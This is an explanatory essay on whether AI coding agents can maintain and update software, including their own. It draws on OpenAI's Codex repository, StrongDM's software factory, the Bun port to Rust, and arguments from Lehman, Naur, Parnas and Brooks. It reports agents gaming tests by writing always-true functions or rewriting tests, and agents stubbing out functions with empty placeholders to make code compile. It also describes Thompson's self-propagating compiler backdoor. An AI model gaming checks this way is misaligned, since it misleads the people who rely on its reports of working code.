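# Can AI systems that write all of their own software keep it working and up to date?

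## What maintaining and updating software involves

Software maintenance means repairing a program's faults after it has gone into use, keeping it running as the machines and rules around it change, and adding what its users turn out to need. By most estimates, this costs more over a program's life than writing it did. Until recently, human programmers did both. Since 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have taken over much of the writing. They produce most of the new code at some companies, and one product, built inside OpenAI, contains no code typed by a person. It is an open question whether such systems could also maintain software for years without a programmer stepping in, including the programs and models that make up the AI systems themselves.

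Opinions fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that AI systems can keep their own software working and up to date, or soon will be able to. The second holds that machine intelligence is not enough for this. The third expects AI systems to manage the code well enough, but thinks they will still need people to decide what the software is for and companies to supply chips, electricity and models. Some of this disagreement is real, and some comes from people using "maintain" and "software" in different senses.

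### How programmers change a program

A payroll program, for example, reads staff hours and salaries, works out the tax and pays everyone at the end of the month. Its source code, the text that programmers write, is kept in a repository, which also holds the full history of changes to the code. Each recorded change is called a commit and includes its author, its date and usually a line on its purpose. A programmer on a team usually proposes commits through a pull request rather than adding them directly to the shared version. Colleagues read and debate the pull request, then either merge it (accept it into the shared code) or reject it.

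Most projects also have a test suite, a set of programs that check that the software behaves as expected. One test might enter an employee who earns 3,000 a month and check that the program withholds exactly 412 in tax. Under continuous integration, a server runs the suite on every proposed change and blocks the change if a test fails. This mainly catches regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before. For example, a change to how the program rounds overtime might make pension contributions a cent short. A test that covers pensions would alert the programmer within hours. Without one, the staff would discover the error at the end of the month, and the team would roll back the change by restoring the earlier version.

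Some problems build up without causing any test to fail. Technical debt is poor structure that makes each later change slower or riskier. For example, if the tax rate is typed into forty places in the code instead of one, the program works until the rate changes and somebody has to find all forty. An inherited defect is an error from an earlier change that later changes build on. If an early version of the payroll program dropped the cents from every salary, and the pension module and the bank export both came to rely on whole numbers, correcting the error would break both of them, even though they currently run.

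### What an agent is

A model here is a trained neural network that produces text and code. It stores what it learned in training as a very large set of numbers, called weights. On its own, a model only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands, edit code and continue over many steps. That program is called the scaffold, and it is ordinary software made up of prompts, tools, memory and control logic.

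Suppose an employee complains that her overtime is wrong. The scaffold sends the complaint to the model with a list of permitted commands. The model returns a command to search the repository for "overtime". The scaffold runs the search and sends back the results, and the model returns a command to open one of the files. The exchange continues in this way as the agent edits the code, runs the test suite, gets a failure, edits the code again and opens a pull request. The model's weights usually don't change during this process, so anything the agent learned about the payroll program is lost afterwards unless it was saved in the repository or the scaffold's memory. By contrast, a programmer who has maintained the same system for ten years remembers much of how it works.

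The agent may well write the tests too. If it misread the tax rule when it wrote the calculation, it can easily repeat the mistake in the tests, which then pass even though every payslip is wrong. An external check might catch the mistake. The term covers any test, reference program or user verdict that did not come from the agent being checked.

### Four kinds of maintenance

In 1976 the information-systems researcher E. Burton Swanson divided software maintenance into corrective, adaptive and perfective work, and later standards added preventive work. A single change in tax law can require all four kinds of work.

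Suppose the government introduces a new tax band from January. Adaptive maintenance fits a program to changed surroundings, so a programmer adds the band to the payroll program before the first payday of the year. Corrective maintenance repairs faults. In February, somebody finds that the program used the old bands for a payment dated 1 January because a date comparison was off by a day, and a programmer fixes the comparison. Perfective maintenance improves a program that already works, for example by adding a line to the payslip that explains to staff why their pay changed. Preventive maintenance prevents future faults. After having to find forty copies of the tax rate, the programmer replaces them with a single dated table so that nobody misses a copy next year.

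Bennet Lientz and Swanson surveyed data-processing departments in the late 1970s and found that repairs took about a fifth of the maintenance effort, while improvements took more than half. Later researchers, who counted actual changes instead of asking managers, found a considerably larger share of repairs. By either measure, an agent that only fixes reported bugs leaves much of the work undone.

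Software is self-maintaining if it keeps doing what it already does, and machines find and repair its faults without human action. It is self-updating if it also changes to meet new needs and new surroundings without human action. For example, a payroll program that was only self-maintaining would keep applying last year's tax bands after the bands had changed. The distinction is a little blurry, because an operating-system upgrade that breaks a program is a change in its surroundings but looks like a fault to its users.

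### Why some programs have to keep changing

Not every program has this problem. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, drew the relevant distinction in a 1980 paper, *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*. Some programs have a fixed specification. A routine that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is right or wrong by a definition that has not moved since Euclid, and once it is right nobody need touch it for the sake of the mathematics. Other programs are embedded in the world. Tax law, banks and staff surround the payroll program, and none of them hold still. The program even disturbs its own surroundings: once payslips come out automatically, the accountants rearrange their month around them and start asking for reports that would not have occurred to anyone before. (Lehman also had an intermediate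 kind, for problems such as chess that one can state exactly but in practice solve only approximately.)

Lehman proposed several laws for programs embedded in the world. The law of continuing change is that such a program must keep changing or become steadily less useful. The law of increasing complexity is that as such a program changes, it grows more complex and its structure deteriorates, unless somebody works to maintain or reduce the complexity.

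Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, a program becomes more complex as it is changed, unless work is done to prevent this. People who cite the law often leave out that condition, which makes the decline of any long-lived program seem inevitable. Suppose an agent makes *n* changes a month that each add *a* units of complexity, and *m* clean-ups that each remove *r*. Complexity then grows whenever *na* is larger than *mr*. If the agent does ten times as much of both, complexity rises or falls ten times as fast, but in the same direction. Changing the direction would take a larger share of effort spent on clean-ups, which human teams tend to skip under a deadline but agents may be able to do with little effort. Lehman also generalised from a handful of large systems written by people, so his laws are a reason to look for growing complexity in machine-written code, but they don't prove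 that it is unavoidable.

### Writing, keeping and deciding

The statement "AI now runs its own software" can mean at least three things. The first is that AI writes the code. An agent might have typed every line of a payroll program, even though an accountant spotted the new tax law, one programmer asked for the change and another approved it. The second is that AI keeps the code working. If the payment run crashes at night on an unusual character in somebody's name, an agent detects the crash, finds the cause and repairs it without human help. The third is that AI decides how the program should change and makes those changes, which includes finding out about the new tax law and judging whether the company's contractors should also be on the system. Evidence that agents write code well is some evidence that they could repair it, but much weaker evidence that they would know what to build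 next.

A much older technology shows how far apart building and maintaining can be. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and a self-hosting compiler is one whose own source code is in the language it translates, so that it can translate itself. GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally does this in stages when someone builds it from source:

1. An existing compiler translates the new source code into a working copy of the new compiler.
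2. That copy translates the same source code again, which gives a second copy.
3. The second copy translates the source code once more, and the build process compares the result with the second copy. They should match.

GCC has now built itself twice with no human intervention between builds, but it has not maintained itself. A fault in the source code carries through every stage. GCC also cannot produce instructions for a new kind of processor until someone writes the code to do so. The final comparison is useful, but it shows only that the compiler is consistent with itself.

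Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Someone tampers with a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and adds the same tampering whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler. The backdoor then survives every rebuild, even if the source code is clean.

### Which software counts as "their own"

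An agent that looks after a payroll program depends on a good deal more than the payroll program. "All of their own software" might cover any of these layers:

- the product itself
- its tests and tools, including the scripts that build and release it
- the agent's scaffold
- the code that trains the model, and the weights that come out of the training
- the operating system, and the hardware beneath it

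Claims that AI wrote all of a product usually concern the top of this list. The scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent can in principle edit its own, though a bad edit could disable the agent. A training run produces a model's weights, so there is no line of code to correct when the model behaves in an unwanted way. Engineers can work around the behavior in the scaffold, but removing it from the model generally requires more training, which takes data, processors and money. The bottom of the list is hardware, where somebody has to manufacture a replacement for a failed memory chip and plug it in.

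### How much code AI writes now

The best-known figures come from companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging as of May. Before the company released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The count covers lines that went into production and that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other programs generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

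Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing gives a newer figure. Business Standard, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reported from it that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), pointed out that the company does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or make clear how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The figure also serves as advertising for Claude Code, which Anthropic sells.

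Doubt about such numbers has been justified before. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. About seven months later, after articles reported that this had happened at Anthropic, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disputed the claim in its essay *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* If the company's own later figures are right, the prediction came true there about a year late.

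The volume of code has also grown, though the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Anthropic put the typical engineer's merged code per day in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the 2024 level, and said this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. For the third quarter, Business Standard, again citing the filing, reports more than 45 times the 2024 level. Output per engineer may have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, but it is at least as likely that the figures were counted differently, since the first covers the typical engineer's merged code and the second is an average of code "contributed".

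AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. In April 2026 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the share at 75% in *Cloud Next '26*, all of it approved by engineers. By October he was calling the number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, Hindustan Times reported in *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He preferred to talk about results. In the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest Gemini model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks fell by a third, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*.

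No one has measured how much of the software industry's code AI writes. EconoTimes, in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. The amount of code to maintain is growing fast. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's repositories, received roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic.

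All the percentages are self-reported, and they measure who wrote new code, not who kept the old code working. A company could reach 100% with agents that only add features while its engineers deal with every failure, or report 50% even though agents do all the repairs. At Anthropic, people still set the goals and review the results. The company describes human review as a new bottleneck, and it separately measures how much of its AI research Claude leads.

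Pichai's rollback figure comes closest to measuring maintenance, because a rollback often means that somebody caught a regression. If both his numbers are plain counts, the proportion of changes that engineers had to reverse roughly halved. But Mint cautions that the figures do not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI, or whether it will last. Four weeks is also far too short for the effects of technical debt or inherited defects to appear.

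## The case that machine-written software can maintain itself

Most people who make this case are engineers who already run software this way, and they make it more in blog posts and interviews than in academic papers. They readily admit that agents get changes wrong, but they claim that with the right checks, an unreliable agent can leave a program no worse than it was before. Agents could then keep changing the program for as long as anyone wanted it.

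### How the argument runs

Programmers maintain software one change at a time. Ten years of work on a payroll program might consist of a few thousand changes, such as adding a tax band or fixing a crash caused by an odd character in somebody's name, and few of them would take a programmer longer than a week. Agents already complete changes of that size, and engineers can usually divide bigger jobs into pieces that small. On this view, an agent can maintain the program without understanding all ten years of work, as long as it makes each change well.

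Agents forget what they learn on a job, so proponents keep everything in the repository, including the code, the reasons for each design decision, the plans in progress and a list of known defects. A new agent reads what it needs before it starts. Human teams rarely write this much down, partly because it is easier to ask a colleague.

Tests then decide which changes stay. Suppose a fraction *p* of an agent's attempts are good, and the test suite passes all of those but also lets through a fraction *q* of the bad ones. The share of bad changes among the accepted ones is then

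(1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If an agent's changes are right only 60% of the time and its tests miss one bad change in twenty, about 3% of the changes accepted into the program will be bad. Each accepted change takes roughly 1.6 attempts, which is acceptable if attempts are inexpensive. But if the tests miss half of the bad changes, the share rises to 25%. The result depends mostly on *q*, the share of bad changes that the tests miss, which is likely to be high when agents write their own tests. Even 3% adds up over thousands of changes, so the argument also depends on later agents finding and repairing the bad changes that were accepted.

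Because agents' labor is cheap, they can clean up code every night, and they can find the work themselves. Business Today described setups in which an agent runs at intervals, examines a repository, identifies what needs doing and assigns the tasks to other agents. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that he no longer writes prompts himself and instead talks to an agent that prompts the others. According to the same article, the limit is computing costs, since agents that keep calling models and checking each other's output use up large budgets quickly.

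The last part of the argument relies on models continuing to improve. If today's model can't fix a defect, a later one may be able to, as long as the program stays in reasonable shape until then. Human teams, by contrast, often lose knowledge of a system when its designers leave and newcomers take over. The strength of this argument depends on whether models improve faster than the problems in the software get worse.

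### Von Neumann's threshold

People have long worried that anything a machine makes must be a little worse than the machine itself, so a long chain of machines building machines would deteriorate. John von Neumann, one of the mathematicians behind the modern computer, discussed this in a December 1949 lecture, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

He asked his audience to imagine a machine floating in a large container among a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, which it can join together to build things, including other machines. It seems obvious that the product should be simpler than the machine that builds it. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it produces, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a full description of that machine plus the rules for assembling it. But it seems equally obvious that living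 things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over the course of evolution they have given rise to far more complicated ones.

Von Neumann thought that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only machines simpler than itself, but that a larger one can build machines as complex as itself or more so. He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions for a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, though he said he had no good estimate.

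The machine avoids the contradiction by using its instructions in two ways. One component reads them and builds whatever they describe. Another copies them without interpreting them, and the new machine receives the copy. If the instructions describe the machine itself, it builds a second machine that can do the same. A change in the instructions passes to the offspring, much like a mutation. Source code works similarly, since a compiler interprets it and a repository copies it.

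According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes on the lectures, von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection can begin. He regarded self-replication as trivial, because crystals replicate without growing more complex. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proves a formal version of the threshold. It assigns each entity a "generation rank" and shows that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to descendant. Only entities whose rank reaches the threshold can avoid this decline.

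No general principle forces a machine's products to be worse than the machine, so nobody can rule out self-maintaining software on that ground alone. The argument does not show which side of a threshold today's agents are on. Von Neumann had no definition of "complication", by which he roughly meant the difficulty of what a machine can do. He also took the supply of parts for granted, and remarked that this threw away half the problem, possibly the more important half.

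Von Neumann's machine assembles a complete new machine from sound parts, whereas an agent edits a program that already exists. The danger is that a bad edit stays in the program and later edits come to rely on it. His argument provides no way to tell a good edit from a bad one. In software, tests and users have to do that job, as selection does in nature.

Some engineers nevertheless believe they have seen agents cross such a threshold. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) dates it to October 2024, when Anthropic released the second version of its model Claude 3.5. Justin McCarthy co-founded StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who may use a firm's computer systems. Before that release, he writes, an agent that worked on a program over many rounds piled up misunderstandings, duplicated code and incompatible libraries until the product collapsed. Afterwards,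 long runs began to "compound correctness rather than error". He gives no error counts, so this is a practitioner's impression, though he and his team later relied on it in their work.

### OpenAI's experiment

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), from OpenAI, is probably the most detailed account of a team trying all this. In late August 2025, Lopopolo and a few colleagues opened an empty repository and banned themselves from writing any code in it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started from a small set of existing templates and wrote everything: the product, the tests, the documentation, the release tools and even its own instructions file.

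Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team, which had grown from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, some daily, and a few outside testers had it too. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

At first, Codex could not assemble a whole feature, so the engineers broke each goal into smaller pieces and had it build those first. When it failed at something, they looked for the missing tool or information and had Codex add it. Among other things, they enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs. Codex could then reproduce a bug in the running program and check that its fix worked. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers were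 asleep.

The team first tried to solve the memory problem with one large file of instructions, but the file left less room for the task and went out of date without anybody noticing. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents. It points to a folder of design documents, plans with decision logs, a list of known technical debt and a quality grade for each part of the product. Automatic checks look for broken links and missing entries, and an agent regularly searches for documentation that no longer matches the code. If engineers settle a design question in a chat, somebody has to record the decision in the repository, because Codex has no access to the chat.

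The team also imposed a strict structure much earlier than a group of that size normally would. Code in each business area is divided into six layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies may run in only one direction. Programs called linters, which Codex also wrote, reject any change that breaks this rule, and their error messages include instructions for fixing it.

Agents do most of the code review. Codex checks its own change, requests reviews from other agents and revises the change until they approve it. People may review a pull request but don't have to. The team has few checks that can block a merge because it thinks that, with so many changes coming through, fixing a mistake afterwards does less harm than waiting. Lopopolo concedes that having so few checks would be irresponsible in a project where changes come slowly.

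Despite all this, the code began to deteriorate. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including the poor ones, so clumsy solutions spread. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they could not keep up. They then wrote down rules, such as using shared utilities and never guessing the format of incoming data, and scheduled agents to scan the repository for violations. Those agents update the quality grades and open small clean-up pull requests, most of which take a person less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

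This is the best evidence so far for the claim that cleaning up code can take little effort, since agents took over much of the work needed, under Lehman's law, to keep complexity down. But Lopopolo does not report how much technical debt there was before and after. The engineers no longer spent their Fridays on cleanup, which may mean that the debt stopped growing, or only that it was growing in ways the rules didn't cover.

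People still set priorities, turned users' complaints into criteria that a finished change had to meet, and judged the results. They also noticed what the agents were missing, which is arguably the hardest part of maintenance. The main gap, which Lopopolo acknowledges, is that the team does not yet know how the structure of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years.

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, observed in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that all the measures in the write-up concern the internal quality of the code, and that it didn't explain how the team checked that the product does what it should. She also noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and doubted whether the method would be worth the effort in older codebases that have grown without such rules.

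### The same codebase some months later

Latent Space published a podcast interview with Lopopolo, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, in April 2026. By then, most human review took place after a change had been merged. Lopopolo compared himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organization, who reads a sample of the code to find out where the teams are struggling.

The interview provides some evidence on the bet on better models, because the team had used five of them on the codebase, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. At the end of December, the team was merging about three and a half pull requests per engineer per day. When the engineers returned from the holidays, they began using GPT-5.2, and the rate rose to between five and ten, with no other work done on the repository in between. This is about as close to a clean comparison as this experiment offers, although it measures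 the number of changes, not their quality.

New models also created maintenance work. With GPT-5.3, Codex gained the ability to run commands in the background and became less likely to wait for slow ones. The engineers decided that the whole program had to build in under a minute, and they went through four build systems in a week to achieve this. This is adaptive maintenance, which responds to a change in the software's environment. Here, the change was in the model that maintained the software. Agents could rework the build quickly, but people decided that it was necessary.

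The team also had to adjust how agents reviewed changes. At first, the agent that had written a change acted on every comment from the reviewing agent, and some changes got stuck in revision loops and were never finished. The team told the reviewing agents to lean toward merging and let the writing agents postpone or reject comments. This ended the loops but made review easier to pass.

A single repair can lead to a lasting rule. When an alarm went off because a network call had no time limit, Lopopolo could ask Codex to add the limit and to update the reliability guide to require one on every network call. Reviewing agents could then apply that rule to future changes. The team also collected the logs of its coding sessions and ran agents over them each day to find out what information had been missing.

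Even so, a person still started each release and approved a brief trial of the application before it went to users. Lopopolo spent most of his time on entirely new products and on the most difficult restructuring, where models did worst. He said he often lost track of the state of the code, and the team met for 45 minutes every day so that everyone knew what had changed. The product was a desktop application and did not have to meet the reliability targets of a payment service, for example, so mistakes did fairly little harm. It was also only about half a year old, whereas Lehman's laws concern systems that change over many years.

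### StrongDM's software factory

McCarthy's team at StrongDM went further than OpenAI's by also banning people from reviewing code. The team started on 14 July 2025, and McCarthy published his account on 6 February 2026, so it covers just under seven months. StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting problems at the level of the whole system.

The team soon had trouble with tests. An agent that has to make a test pass can write a function that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test but is otherwise useless. It can also rewrite the test to match the code. McCarthy's team therefore describes what users want to do in end-to-end "scenarios", often stored outside the codebase as an external check. A model judges how the software performs, and the team estimates what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy a user.

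The software also depends on outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, which limit how often a program may call them. The team had agents build copies of six of them, with the same interfaces and edge cases. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. McCarthy says engineers could always have built such copies, but it never made economic sense.

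Both measures reduce *q*, the share of bad changes that get through. But each imitation is only as good as the agents' knowledge of the original service, and it goes out of date when that service changes its behavior, so it is one more program to maintain.

There is some outside evidence that the factory exists. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) saw a demonstration of the team's work before it became public. But a demonstration can't show whether the code was still easy to change. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) announced the company's acquisition on 5 March, four weeks after McCarthy's account.

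### Rewriting instead of repairing

If code costs almost nothing to produce, perhaps it can be rewritten instead of repaired. OpenAI's team already works this way on a small scale. When a person rejects a pull request, the program that coordinates the agents discards the whole attempt and has an agent start again, ideally after somebody has worked out what went wrong.

Lopopolo's team has also tried it with a complete system. One agent writes a specification of an existing program. A second agent, without access to the original, builds a new program from the specification. A third compares the two programs and corrects the specification, and the cycle repeats until a new build closely matches the original. If this worked in general, technical debt would be much less of a problem, because each version could start from a clean specification instead of the previous version's code.

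Programmers have traditionally been wary of rewrites, because a team that starts over spends a year or more getting back to where it was while its users wait for repairs. The best-known recent challenge to that view is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

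His reason for switching was a steady stream of memory errors. Zig leaves it to the programmer to release memory when a program has finished with it, and Bun kept releasing memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program ever runs. The port went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
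2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for reasons why it was wrong.
3. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at a time.
4. They ran Bun's existing test suite and made repairs until every test passed on all six platforms.

At list prices this would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, and says the team realistically would never have done it. The agents needed supervision, and he spent most of the 11 days watching them. Early on, several of them disrupted each other's work by running careless repository commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. In each case he changed the instructions instead of fixing the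 code by hand.

The result seems good. The new version fixes 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times in a row, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found a version number in his copy that supports this. Sumner also lists 19 regressions, all since fixed, that a test suite with more than a million checks did not catch.

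One regression came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs it, but Rust leaves it out of the version that goes to users, so the feature worked for developers and broke for everybody else. Another occurred because an agent put in a temporary number and never replaced it. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded. It also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

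*Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, an essay by a developer who reviews code on a fifteen-year-old project, argues that routine rewriting throws away the most valuable part of a program. Somebody may have spent weeks steering an agent toward the right behavior, and a rewrite six months later would lose that guidance. Users also come to depend on behavior nobody promised them, such as the order of items in a file or the speed of a response, which is known as Hyrum's law. Old code, whether a person or a machine wrote it, has been tested by real use in a way that new code has not. According to the essay, having a second agent review the first does not help much, because somebody still has to state precisely what the system should do.

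The Bun port is less of a counterexample to this than it may seem. Sumner kept two guides to how the old program behaved: the Zig code, which the agents could consult line by line, and a test suite, which worked on the new version without changes because it was written in a third language, TypeScript. The port therefore shows that agents can cheaply move a large program to a new language when a detailed record of its correct behavior exists. But Sumner also asked for a translation that closely followed the old structure and left improvements for later, so we learn little from the port about whether a rewrite can fix years of bad design.

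A payroll program that agents had written from the start might have no such record. If its code and tests shared a mistake, a rewrite that passed the tests would keep the mistake, and a specification extracted from the old code would list it as a requirement. Rewriting can deal with code that has become hard to change, but it can't establish what the program should have done.

It also takes a model that is available when needed. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely wanted to hear more about the port, but Sumner was reluctant to say much because US export controls had made the model that did the work unavailable.

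## The case that machine intelligence falls short

Repairing or rewriting software well requires understanding it, and critics of machine maintenance doubt that agents understand it well enough. Many of these critics are programmers who use agents themselves. The core of their case comes from three papers about human programmers, published between 1985 and 1994.

### "Not yet" and "never"

People who say machine intelligence falls short may be making either of two claims. The "not yet" claim is that today's agents can't handle the whole development of a large system, from working out what it should do through years of later changes. This claim could become false as models improve. The "never" claim is that no machine of this kind could do the job, however much it improved. The failures of present agents can't establish this claim, which needs a reason why the missing ability can't come from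 more training, more memory or a better scaffold.

Around the turn of 2026, Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* argued that AI that improves itself had not yet arrived, because people still had to set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes counted as progress. The article also cited METR, a research group that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. In November 2025, METR had rated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. About half a year later, according to the essay *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* (2026), METR was running out of tasks long enough to test Anthropic's Mythos. The 2025 figure was soon out of date, but people still set the goals at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

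The phrase "a machine of this kind" is also vague. If later agents had weights that changed as they worked, a critic could say that these were a new kind of machine and that "never" was true of the old kind. The critic might be right, but we could no longer use the claim to judge whether AI can maintain software.

### The program in its makers' heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued against the common view of what programmers produce. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he wrote that their main product is an understanding of how the program handles its part of the world. He called this understanding a theory and regarded the code and documentation as secondary.

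His best example is a compiler. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, extensive written notes on the design, and group A's personal advice. Even so, several of its major proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. They relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

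Naur took his notion of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Somebody who has a theory of a payroll program can explain which part of the tax rules each piece of code deals with, justify the way it is written, and work out where a new kind of bonus belongs. The last of these is the hardest to write down, because the new bonus resembles the existing ones in some ways and not others, and the programmer has to see which resemblances matter. Naur argued that nobody can reduce this judgement to rules, just as nobody can write down criteria for recognising a face or a tune.

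On this view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running for years, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can handle intelligently. New programmers can learn the theory by working closely with people who already have it. Naur called rebuilding it from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and he advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

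Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, compares an agent that begins without memory to a new team whose predecessors have all left, and the agent is in that position every time it starts. He thinks that agents do build theories of how a system works, but they can't retain them. Their logs show them forming a guess, testing it and revising it, and they sometimes find the cause of a bug before he does.

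Goedecke relies heavily on his own theory of the system. He rejects about 80% of his agents' output almost immediately, and only about half of the rest ends up in a pull request. If a tenth of an agent's attempts were good, and tests replaced him and missed one bad change in twenty, about 31% of the accepted changes would be bad, compared with 3% if 60% of attempts were good. This is only an illustration, since some of the output he rejects is answers to questions, not code. But he rejects work that doesn't fit the system, and tests rarely check for that, so they might well miss more than one bad change in twenty.

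The usual reply is to keep the design knowledge in the repository, as OpenAI's team did. The compiler case counts against this reply, because group B had extensive design documents and still went wrong. However, Naur's reason for thinking that documents must fail is weaker now than it was in 1985. He argued that no set of rules could capture the resemblances that matter, but a trained network can learn resemblances from examples without written criteria, as it does with faces. His argument therefore applies much less to a network that reads the repository and makes the judgement itself than to a rulebook for maintaining a program. Such a network still lacks long experience with the particular program.

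That also limits what agents can gain from his advice to start again. The Bun port suggests that they would be able to do so. But he expected the human team to keep the understanding it gained from solving the problem, and an agent loses that understanding when the session ends.

### Changes by people who don't know the design

David Parnas, a Canadian software engineer, had more faith in documents than Naur did. *Software Aging* (1994) describes a student who had to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The task forced the student to study every routine carefully, and the program worked again after he suggested some changes. Naur could answer that the student had built a new theory, which might differ from the author's. But a new theory may be good enough for maintenance if it fits the code.

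Parnas thought that programs age in two ways. Some age because nobody changes them. He believed that a program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but that nobody would want to use it. Others age because people change them. He called these changes "ignorant surgery" when the people making them don't understand the design.

Suppose a payroll program keeps every amount in cents, and only the bank export converts them to euros. Somebody who doesn't know this adds a bonus module that works in euros. Maintainers now have to know both the rule and the exception. After many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never did. The program also grows, because adding code is easier than modifying code that nobody understands well. Each later change then requires edits in more places,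 which are harder to find. Parnas mentioned systems in which fixing an error introduced, on average, more than one new error. Often their owners could only abandon the product or stop repairing it.

Agents seem prone to what Parnas called "ignorant surgery", changing a program without understanding its design, because each one reads only part of the program, makes its change and ends its session. Parnas recommended precise documentation and design reviews by somebody responsible for the program's long-term future. Many of the reasons he gave for programmers neglecting both were human, such as hurrying to release the next version, finding documentation dull and resenting reviews by colleagues. A team can require an agent to update the documentation after every change, and can reject the change if the agent doesn't.

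Parnas's other reasons also apply to agents. He complained that designers imitate the designs they have seen, few of which were easy to change, and a model's training data contains an enormous number of such designs. An agent that misunderstands the bonus module will also describe it wrongly, and later agents will read the description. Parnas thought even excellent habits could only slow software aging, because making a design easy to change depends on guessing which changes will come.

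### Deciding what to build

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that the main difficulty in building software arises before any code exists, in deciding precisely what to build. He separated the accidental difficulties of programming, which come from poor tools, from the essential ones, which come from the problem itself, and considered this decision the hardest of the essential ones. Clients don't know what they want in enough detail, and he thought they could not specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

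Brooks used this to estimate how much any new tool could achieve. If a tool eliminates the accidental share *a* of the work, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. If half the work is accidental, a perfect tool only doubles the speed. A tenfold gain requires nine-tenths of the work to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that so much accidental work was left. An agent that writes code instantly still has to find out what the code should do.

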